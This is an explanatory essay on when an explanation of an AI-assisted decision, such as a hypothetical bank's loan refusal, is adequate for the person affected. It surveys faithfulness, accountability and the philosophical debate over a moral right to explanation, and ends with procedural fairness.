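# When an explanation of an AI decision is adequate for the person it affects

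## Automated decisions and the explanations people receive

An explanation of an AI-assisted decision is an account of how or why the decision came out as it did. Landlords, employers, courts, insurance companies and public agencies all use AI systems to make decisions that may affect people's rights, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation often gives them an explanation, and in some fields the law requires one. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what the explanation must be like to give that person what they are owed, and about whether an explanation given after the decision can help anyone hold the organisation responsible. The *decision-maker* is the organisation that makes a decision with the help of an AI model, and the *decision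 subject* is the person the decision is about.

### From features to a decision

Dana, a hypothetical applicant, earns $38,000 a year, owes 85 per cent of her credit card limit and asks a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank turns her down. It could not know in advance whether she would repay, so it used a model it had fitted to the records of past borrowers. The pieces of information about a person that a model takes as input are called *features*. Here they were Dana's income, her card use and the size of the loan.

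One of the simplest models for this job is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With made-up weights, the bank's model might look like this:

score = 1.2 + 0.04 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 2 × share of card limit in use − 0.02 × loan (in thousands of dollars)

Dana's score is 1.2 + 1.52 − 1.70 − 0.30 = 0.72. The standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), gives an estimated repayment probability of 0.67.

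To turn a probability into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, and Dana's bank lends only above 0.75. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one, because it sets how much risk of a wrong decision the decision-maker will accept. With a threshold of 0.65, Dana would have got her loan from the same model with the same features. If the model's estimate of 0.67 is exactly right, about two in three applicants with Dana's features would repay, but the bank refuses all of them. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these mistaken refusals from cases in which the model's estimate is wrong or the bank's records contain an error, such as an income of $83,000 entered as $38,000. In those cases, the refusal may breach even the bank's own standard.

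### Secret models and models too complex to follow

With the formula, Dana could check the refusal on a pocket calculator, but in practice she usually can't. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) applies the term "black box" both to a model that is proprietary and to one that is too complicated for any human to comprehend. A company that keeps a simple formula secret could fix the problem by publishing it, but publishing a large neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, would do little to help people understand it. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a trained model can contain millions of interdependent elements, and that people may be unable to grasp its full decision-making criteria even when they have access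 to all of them.

A secret model may be more complex than it needs to be. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, the secret model survives because nobody has an obvious way to make money from three short rules.

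The three rules are an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to read its rule directly. So is the formula that refused Dana, although *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) adds that reading a logistic regression still takes some expertise. If nobody can read the model, the decision-maker has to rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), such an explanation describes how the model behaved rather than revealing how it functions. It can be global, covering the model's general tendencies, or local, covering one output, such as this bank's refusal of Dana's loan.

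### Three explanations of one refusal

In the United States, a lender that denies an application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain. Dana's letter might contain a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output:

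> "Compared with an average applicant, your card use accounts for 60 per cent of your lower score, your income for 32 per cent and the size of the loan for 8 per cent."

These shares follow from the formula above if the average applicant earns $50,000, uses 40 per cent of the card limit and asks for $9,000. A different comparison would give different shares.

Or the bank might send a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which changes to the features would have produced a different output:

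> "We would have approved the loan if your income had been $9,500 higher."

This is also true of the formula, since an income of $47,500 raises the probability to just over 0.75. The bank could also have truthfully told Dana that, at her present income, she would have got the loan if she had been using 66 per cent of her card limit instead of 85 per cent. Somebody at the bank, or a default setting in its software, determined which explanation she received.

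The bank might instead have a language model write the reason:

> "We were unable to approve your application because your existing commitments suggest that further repayments could strain your monthly budget."

Of the three, this explanation sounds most like a loan officer's, and it is the hardest to check. The formula does not use a monthly budget as an input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Its example is a text generator that learns from written explanations and then describes another model's decision. The generator's text is convincing but is not guaranteed to match what the other model did.

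### What the applicant might want to know

The bank's engineers may ask whether the system works as intended, but Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that a person affected by a decision is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair, or what to do differently next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) sort the purposes of explanations into three kinds, each corresponding to a question Dana could ask the bank.

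Someone who asks "Is it defensible for you to decide about loans in this way?" is asking for a *justification*, meaning reasons that show a decision, or the use of a model, to be defensible. Huang and Grote apply the word only to the use of the model as a whole, across everyone it may affect, but they note that another philosopher, Dishaw, thinks a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Evidence that the model predicts reliably and performs similarly for different groups counts toward justification. Dana cannot test for these things herself. Huang and Grote place that burden on the developers and the decision-maker, and hold that the public is entitled to an assurance that competent people have done the work.

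If Dana asks "What can I change so that you lend to me next time?", she wants *recourse*, a way to get a better decision in future. She is assuming the refusal was correct, or at least not contesting it. A useful answer has to mention things she can change, so telling her about her card balance may help more than telling her about her income.

*Contestation* means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it reviewed or reversed. The matching question is "Was this refusal a mistake, and will you withdraw it?" Dana and the bank are now opponents, because she has to find the error and the bank may prefer that she does not. For a review to start, Huang and Grote require Dana to show evidence of a serious possibility of error, but not to prove that the bank must reverse its decision.

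The same explanation can serve some of these purposes much better than others. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the application if they had been 50 or younger. This is useless as advice, but it may be what the applicant needs to challenge the decision, because it reveals that the model uses age. Even if accurate, it does not justify the decision, because it leaves open whether a bank may hold age against an applicant. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how a result came about and what reasons support it, and argues that a right to explanation must cover both to protect borrowers.

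### Faithfulness and accountability

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes faithfulness from the accuracy of the decision. If Dana would have repaid every cent, the refusal was a mistake, but an explanation that traces it to her card use can still be fully faithful.

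An explanation must also do more than predict the same outputs as the model. Rudin imagines a model that forecasts arrests from age and criminal history, and an explanation that reproduces most of its forecasts from race, which correlates with both. That explanation misstates what the model computes. Rudin also argues that no explanation of a black box can be wholly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. This argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model. It applies less to a counterfactual about Dana's income, which can be exactly true of the model while leaving out nearly everything else about it.

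Researchers have turned the definition into many tests, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these can give conflicting results for the same explanation. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. For example, a model might refuse anyone with heavy card use or a low income, and Dana might have both. An explanation that names only her card use passes the first test, because heavy card use is enough for a refusal, but fails the second, because the model would still refuse her for her low income. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which test to use, and that whoever picks one has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

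*Accountability* concerns people and organisations, whereas faithfulness concerns the relation between an explanation and a model. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies this definition to public bodies that use algorithms. In Dana's case, the actor is the bank, and the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Even a flawless letter would not make the bank accountable if nobody could question the bank about it or make the bank correct a mistake.

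Busuioc also points out that many models only advise a human official, so a full account has to cover both how the model arrived at its output and what the official did with it. If a loan officer saw the figure of 0.67 and was free to lend anyway, an explanation of the model covers only part of the refusal.

### Standards for an adequate explanation

Proposals for what a decision subject should receive come from computer science, law, philosophy and public administration, and their vocabularies differ. Six standards cover most of the ground:

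- The explanation should be true to the model. Phillips and colleagues ask that it correctly reflect the reason for the output, and they allow a simple version to leave out detail that only experts could use.
- It should be understandable to the person who receives it. Mittelstadt notes that an explanation can be correct and complete and still be incomprehensible to its reader, for instance an applicant who wants to know which parts of a financial history mattered most.
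- It should be about relevant reasons. For Mittelstadt this means reasons that answer the question the person is asking. Huang and Grote mention a further wish, to know that the decision rests on legitimate considerations.
- It should be usable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that even an accurate attribution falls short when its reader can do nothing with it, such as challenge the decision or have an error put right. The same work adds that in India the reader may have only a second language and a basic phone to read it with.
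- It should be equally good for different groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, audited four explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the justice system, and found that how closely the explanations approximated the model differed significantly between groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, extend the standard to an equal ability to understand explanations and act on them, which they say no existing metric measures.
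- It should come from someone who must answer for it. Busuioc places responsibility for an algorithm's use with the people who build, buy and operate it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) would also make providers state at the outset what a reader can and cannot conclude from an explanation, so that someone like Dana does not have to work it out alone.

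## Why people are owed an explanation, and the case against

A bank could agree that all six standards describe a good explanation and still deny that it owes Dana one. Some laws require lenders to explain refusals, but a law can demand too much or too little, so what decision-makers owe people morally is a separate question. Philosophers have given several answers, and the letter a bank wrote to Dana would depend on which one it accepted.

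Much of the debate responds to the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022), who argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions.

### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh follows another philosopher, T. M. Scanlon, in treating a right as a limit on what people or institutions may do at their own discretion. Such a limit burdens whoever must respect it, so anyone who proposes a new right has to show that the burden is worth imposing. The argument has five steps:

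1. A limit on discretion amounts to a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy.
3. Opaque institutions are a standing threat to that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

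A cost is tolerable, in Vredenburgh's sense, if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. Showing that the benefits to society outweigh the costs is not enough. Vredenburgh points out in a Stanford HAI interview (*HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*, 2020) that someone with a right can object to its violation even when the system makes things better overall.

*Informed self-advocacy* is a person's ability to understand the rules that govern them, plan around those rules and argue their own case. For Dana, it would include telling the bank or a regulator what she thinks of the bank's lending rules, arranging her finances to qualify, and getting a mistaken refusal corrected. These abilities support one another. Dana has little reason to spend two years paying down her card to satisfy a rule if the bank may misapply it and she has no way to correct the mistake.

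Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty only in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, where some make rules for others and knowledge of the rules is scattered across the organisation. Examples include courts, welfare offices and private organisations that control important goods. Two common moral judgements support the claim: that punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rule, and that competition for scarce positions is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to work out how to qualify.

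Vredenburgh begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and eventually have him executed without telling him the charge. A real example comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to rate its teachers during a school reform that began in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Josef K. faces only human officials, and Vredenburgh accepts that a right to an explanation would apply to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses AI.

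### Kyle Behm's job applications

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, but had received no negative feedback about his behaviour in the jobs he had held since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles workplace discrimination, alleging that using the tests was discriminatory.

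None of the employers had explained its decision. Behm had only the score as evidence, and that was enough for a complaint. A critic of step four might conclude that people need evidence of wrongdoing, which audits can supply more cheaply than explanations. Vredenburgh replies by imagining applicants like Behm whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would never have complained, because people without expertise often cannot see what is wrong with the information an employer used. For example, some employers treat a poor credit score as a sign that an applicant is untrustworthy. Vredenburgh doubts that it is, but an applicant can hardly dispute the inference without knowing that the employer made it.

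This reply is more convincing about credit scores than about Behm. Other applicants in his position have no lawyer in the family, and a free lawyer might help them as much as an explanation would. But filing a complaint is only a start, and to show that a test is unjustified, even a lawyer has to find out why the employer considered it relevant. Vredenburgh also does not take the case to show that employers must explain most of their hiring decisions, and suggests in the Stanford HAI interview that an unsuccessful applicant may be owed no more than a general explanation.

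### Rules, reasons and free experts

Vredenburgh works out what an explanation should contain by asking what people would do with it. To object to a rule, or to show that someone has misapplied it, people need a *normative explanation*, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. US federal agencies publish something similar when they propose a regulation and invite comments. Without such explanations, few citizens could comment usefully on questions such as whether internet providers must treat all data equally. To plan, people need a *causal explanation*, which describes what generally causes the result the rule rewards.

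In Dana's case, the normative part might include the bank's threshold, its policy of counting heavy card use against applicants, and its reasons for both. The causal part would describe what generally helps borrowers repay, whereas a counterfactual explanation would describe the model. Vredenburgh prefers to explain what causes repayment partly because this discourages gaming. An applicant who knows only what the model tracks may improve those figures without becoming better able to repay.

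The fifth step faces a dilemma. A simple explanation costs the bank little but may be too crude to help anyone, while one tailored to each applicant would cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts, similar to welfare caseworkers, who can help them use it. In Indiana, claimants could once phone a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Under a pilot programme that automated eligibility decisions, they received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

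Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, suggests that a general description of the method can be enough. The scheme spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Seasonal workers therefore appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned little or none, and the scheme sent them false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own notice.

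Robodebt's error was in the rule itself, though. If someone at Dana's bank had mistyped her income, a description of the lending rules would not reveal the mistake, and Dana would also need to see the bank's figures about her. Vredenburgh does ask for more personal explanations when more depends on the decision. If an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, the right would even rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, as long as the people competing for them are equally well placed to use it. Vredenburgh adds that an explanation doesn't help someone whose benefits have stopped unless there is also a way to appeal.

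### Trust, agency and due consideration

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin their argument with consent. People who give a company personal data agree to a use the company has described. With machine learning, that description is bound to be incomplete, because companies put data to new and unpredictable uses and a system's logic can change as it learns. Kim and Routledge infer that consent under these conditions requires an assurance of trust, which a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps provide in a way that nothing else does.

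Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. Someone whom a company has harmed or wronged can demand a *remedial explanation* of what happened and why. Other users can ask for an *updating explanation* of how the company has been using their data since they agreed to its terms. When David and Jamie Hansson applied for the Apple Card in 2019, his credit limit was twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said it did not make decisions based on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge consider this general assurance inadequate. They think Jamie Hansson should learn how the system arrived at her limit, including which features it used, which goes beyond Vredenburgh's high-level rules.

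Consent is a poor basis for demanding explanations from a court or a welfare office, which can act without it. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its justification where consent is unnecessary. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for these institutions, because people cannot opt out of them. Both arguments apply in part to a loan like Dana's. She agreed to the bank's terms, but she may not have had much choice if she needed the money.

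Another argument rests on agency, the ability to make plans and act on one's own reasons. People need certain facts to do this, but that doesn't mean they are owed every useful fact. They have a claim to a fact when it bears on something central to their lives and an identifiable person or organisation knows it, or ought to. Suppose a doctor recommends surgery based on an AI model's reading of a scan. To decide whether to go ahead, the patient needs to know the doctor's reasons for operating and for relying on the model. A technical description of the model would not help. Withholding the reasons resembles lying, because both prevent another person from making an informed choice.

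The argument from agency applies to both human and automated decisions, in private life as well as in institutions. It could even entitle people to know why a friend is late. This breadth makes it plausible as an account of ordinary morality but less useful for deciding which explanations the law should require.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have basic duties to consider decision subjects properly, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some concern evidence, and a decision-maker might fail in them by ignoring available evidence about a person or by using evidence that it is morally wrong to use. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule that turns the evidence into a decision. On this view, the bank could wrong Dana even if she never asked for an explanation. If she did ask, a useful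 answer would presumably tell her what evidence the bank had considered and why it led to a refusal.

Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also argue that the people an AI system affects need more than a description of how it works. If Dishaw is right that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision, Dana could still complain that nobody had justified refusing her, even if the bank showed that its model predicts repayment well.

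### Explanations for the political community

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, holds that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community and only secondarily to the people they decide about. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To use power permissibly, the powerful must normally pursue good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. Lazar argues that the last two conditions cannot be met in secret.

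Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer selects them at random and in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. If the constable cannot prove the appointment, it is hard to see why the order should give you any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to grant authority and failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to tell who has it.

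By the same reasoning, a decision-maker that uses AI should be able to show which rules the system applies and whether its training data were appropriate evidence. It should also be able to say whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed the result, and who made the important design choices and on whose authority. These explanations are meant for any reasonably competent citizen. Lazar asks that the decision-maker be able to produce them on demand, and often an explanation of the whole system is enough, so a bank could meet this requirement without ever sending Dana a letter.

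Lazar exempts some decisions, such as whom to befriend or give presents to, because they are entirely a person's own business. A small private lender falls somewhere between a friend and a government. The argument from legitimacy is easier to accept for public agencies and for companies so large that they in effect govern part of people's lives.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also focuses on whole systems and warns that explanations addressed to individuals can increase the state's power over them. Suppose a child protection agency used an algorithm to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them, and they could not tell why the system chose it over other changes. They would learn how to keep their child, but they would also become more dependent on the agency. Pamuk therefore wants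 governments to justify their systems by standards that citizens have decided politically. Her objection is a fair challenge to anyone who cares only about helping people meet the rules, but it applies less to Vredenburgh, because informed self-advocacy includes a say in what the rules are.

### Reasons that a model does not have

The philosopher Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts much of the moral case for explanations but doubts that anyone can supply the ones it calls for. Taylor starts from the idea that we can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. A rejected mortgage applicant might learn that the lender would have approved the application with a longer loan history. That helps with the next application, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant has to know why loan history counted. It might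 be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because it correlates with wealth.

Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanation. With complex models, it may not be possible to reliably identify the factors that made the difference to a decision. Models also have no reasons of their own to give. And if companies had to provide everything the moral case calls for, the public would be scrutinising them far more closely than it ever scrutinised bank managers. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, since people can object to a system that consistently favours the rich without first discovering why it does so.

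The lender has reasons even if the model has none, so the obstacle about reasons is less serious than it seems. Someone decided to rely on a model that uses loan history, and that person can be asked to defend the decision. Taylor replies that companies often keep these reasons secret too. But a right to explanation would end this secrecy, so the secrecy cannot count against the right. Taylor accepts that it would be reasonable to ask a company for its reasons if the company adopted a more open policy.

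Complexity is a harder problem. Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that complexity does not automatically rule out meaningful explanations. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper on European law, instead calls legal rights to explanation a misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. How hard it is to explain a decision depends largely on the model. Anyone who has a formula like the one that refused Dana can work out what made the difference.

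Outcomes cannot replace explanations entirely. Statistics on thousands of loans may show that a bank treats one group worse than another, but Dana cannot learn from them that the bank has recorded her income incorrectly. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. The two approaches can also work together, as they do in US discrimination law. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb under which hiring looks suspect if the selection rate for a protected group is 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group. An employer whose hiring shows this pattern may have to justify its practice.

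### Are the cases too rare for a right?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They examine a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms that citizens can accept. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what matters. They also reject demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

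Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. A defender of the right can reply that Dana can't know whether hers is one of the rare cases until she reads an explanation. A right of appeal also helps only the minority whose cases were decided wrongly, and it makes sense to give it to everyone because nobody can identify that minority in advance.

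This reply fails if simpler safeguards would catch the same errors. Access to her own records would let Dana spot a mistyped income, and independent testing of models, which Grote and Paulo propose, could catch a model that predicts badly. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, likewise argue for giving explainability a more limited role, and note the criticism that post-hoc explanations merely rationalise what a black box has already done. Explanations are hardest to replace when the records are correct and the model predicts well on the whole, but a particular refusal rests on something indefensible. For example, a personality test could predict performance fairly well and still shut out a capable worker because of an illness. The case for a general right to an explanation depends heavily on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

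### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, dispute the link between self-advocacy and explanation. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They contend that both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance.

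An experienced editor, for example, may recognise a promising first novel without being able to list what makes it promising. If the publisher had to give every rejected author reasons that an outsider could check, the editor might start to rely on word counts and sales of similar books, and choose worse novels as a result. Cordasco and Véliz see the same problem in AI systems. Because requiring detailed explanations would systematically make decisions worse, they conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. They accept that decision-makers sometimes owe people detailed explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

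This objection has little force against a welfare office, which applies criteria the law has already fixed. Credit is harder to classify. Dana's bank knew it wanted borrowers who would repay, but it had to discover from past records which features predict repayment. Even where the criteria have to be discovered, the loss of accuracy may be small or zero, as with Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests.

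Vredenburgh's proposal avoids some of the conflict by letting the bank keep its complex model and explain it with simpler rules. This makes the explanation less reliable, since a rule that is roughly right about most applicants may be wrong about the one reading it. Vredenburgh accepts this for some complex systems where benefits are at stake. Cordasco and Véliz could fairly answer that an unreliable explanation is a weak basis for arguing one's case.

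*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends the demand for explanations on procedural grounds and proposes that organisations avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the outputs. They could still use an opaque system to support a high-risk decision, as long as someone can explain the decision itself. For example, a loan officer could use a model to flag applications for closer review, then decide on grounds the bank is willing to state. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on whether the officer's judgement improves on the model's output or makes it worse.

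### AI and human officials

Some sceptics think the whole debate rests on a double standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. They review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems. A loan officer might sincerely tell Dana that her card balance was the reason for the decision, without knowing that her accent had played a part.

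The comparison is a reason to treat people and AI alike, but it does not settle how much explanation to ask of either. If human officials explain themselves badly, we could expect less of AI or more of officials. Vredenburgh's right would apply to both. The argument from agency also supports equal treatment. A doctor who phones a patient to announce heart surgery and gives no reasons treats the patient no better than a hospital that passes on a computer's verdict. People also choose the training data, set the threshold and decide to rely on the result, so no decision is purely the machine's.

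According to Taylor, Günther and Kasirzadeh disagree with Zerilli and colleagues and argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than humans. The scale of these systems gives their conclusion some support. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the past, no individual could have done this without going through legislatures or courts. Pamuk adds that automation can remove the personal contact in which people argue their case to an official.

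Vredenburgh gives a different reason for asking at least as much of algorithms as of people, which is that software can produce explanations easily. This is persuasive only if those explanations are also faithful. The argument from scale avoids this problem, but it mainly supports requiring more information about the system, including who designed it and how it performs. It does not show that Dana's letter must include more than a conscientious loan officer would have told her.

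What the letter must contain, and whether a letter is the right form at all, depends on the ground:

| Ground | Who can ask | What the explanation must say |
|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | People who cannot realistically avoid the institution | Which rules it applies, the main reasons for them, and what generally helps people to meet them |
| Trust and consent | People who have handed over their data | How the company has used the data since then and, if it has harmed someone, what happened in that case and why |
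| Agency | People whose important plans depend on the decision | The reasons for the decision, in a form that helps them choose what to do |
| Due consideration | The decision subject | What evidence the decision-maker considered and how it led to the decision |
| Legitimate power | Mainly the political community | What rules and data the system uses, how robust its results are, who is responsible and who authorised them |

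## Explanation as part of a fair procedure

Suppose the bank accepts one of these grounds and sends Dana a truthful letter about her card use and income. She might still object to how it handled her application. Perhaps nobody asked about the better-paid job she starts next month, or a loan officer took a second look at some applications but not at hers. These are complaints about *procedural fairness*, which is the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. A fair procedure doesn't guarantee the right decision, which even a careless one can reach by luck.

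Giving reasons is part of treating an applicant fairly. The reasons may also be the only evidence she has about the rest of the procedure.

### A say, six rules and respect

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran experiments on ways of settling legal disputes. People, including those who lost, considered a procedure fairer when the two sides presented their own evidence and arguments than when an investigator controlled the presentation. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted a say mainly because it makes a just result more likely.

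*There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) applies two related ideas to automated decisions: process control, the ability to influence which data the decision-maker considers, and outcome control, the ability to appeal against the result or modify it. Dana had little process control because the bank's formula takes three features, and her new job is not one of them. An explanation can show her that she lacked this control, though it cannot give it to her afterwards.

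The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list in 1980. He said people judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the people it affects, and ethical.

Tom Tyler, another psychologist, found in a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents that people's willingness to obey the law depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities acted fairly. Tyler's explanation is that people take their treatment by an authority as a sign of their standing in the community, so they care about respect even when it gains them nothing. Tyler calls an authority legitimate when people believe they ought to obey it. Lazar's example of the town with secret constables concerns legitimacy in a different sense, which is whether an authority actually has the right to give orders. An authority may lack that right even when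 people believe they ought to obey it.

Later researchers treated explanations as a separate part of fairness, called *informational fairness*, which concerns whether people receive adequate and candid reasons. *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) describes how it is supposed to support the other parts: a thorough explanation helps people assess the procedure, and people who consider the procedure fair are more likely to accept the outcome as fair.

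Candour is hard to measure by asking the recipient. The questionnaire in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) has five statements about informational fairness. People rate whether the explanations are thorough, reasonable and suited to the applicant's needs, whether they understand the process, and whether they know enough to judge it. None is about whether the explanation is true, so Dana could give full marks to a letter that misdescribed the model.

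### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Lawyers derive similar requirements from the idea of due process. Before a public body takes something important away from a person, it should notify them, listen to their side and give reasons for its decision. People need notice to prepare their case and reasons to know what to dispute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) holds that the people a decision affects must understand its grounds and have a meaningful opportunity to contest it. It adds that leaving them to work out the process themselves is easier for the government but does not serve justice.

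In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined how automated systems can defeat these safeguards. Programmers building a benefits system for Colorado mistranslated more than 900 of the state's rules into code. A claimant could therefore lose benefits under a rule that no legislature or agency had adopted, and a notice that gave the system's reason would repeat the mistake. A hearing might not help either if the hearing officer trusted the computer. Citron recommended that systems keep a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the system's output.

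As an ethical idea, due process can vary with what is at stake. Few people would expect a bank to hold a hearing on every $15,000 loan, but Dana might be owed a chance to add information before the decision and a person to contact after it. Someone about to lose disability benefits might be owed a full hearing. The Justice Speakers Institute, which writes about the justice system, argues that the main question about algorithms in court is whether defendants have a meaningful opportunity to contest the results, not just whether anyone can explain the system.

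### Leventhal's rules and the refused loan

We can see how much an explanation can contribute by asking what Dana would need to know to check whether each of Leventhal's rules was followed.

*Consistency* means applying the same procedure to everyone and over time. To judge this, Dana would need to know whether the bank used the same formula and the same threshold of 0.75 for everyone who applied that month, and how often loan officers overrode the result. The bank could assure her in the letter that it was consistent, but no explanation of a single refusal can show this, because checking it requires information about other applicants.

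A list of features would help her look for *bias*, which for Leventhal includes self-interest as well as prejudice. If age is on the list, she can challenge its use. If the list contains only income, card use and loan size, the model may still wrongly refuse members of one group more often than others. An explanation of her own refusal cannot rule this out, and she would need error rates for each group to check.

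If the bank's letter quotes its figures about her, Dana can partly check *accuracy* by comparing the recorded income with her payslips. But she would need results for many past borrowers to check whether the formula predicts repayment well.

*Correctability* requires a way to change or reverse a bad decision. The letter should say who reviews refusals, what evidence would count and whether the reviewer may overrule the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that AI could make it much cheaper to tell each person what evidence a successful appeal would need. Dana can find out whether a review office exists by writing to it, but she would need the bank's appeal statistics to learn whether it upheld every refusal last year.

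*Representation* requires that a procedure reflect the concerns of the people it affects. The letter might show whether Dana could have told the bank about her new job. But the rule also covers whether the bank consulted borrowers when it chose its features and threshold. Those choices were made before she applied, so no explanation of her refusal can show that the bank met this rule.

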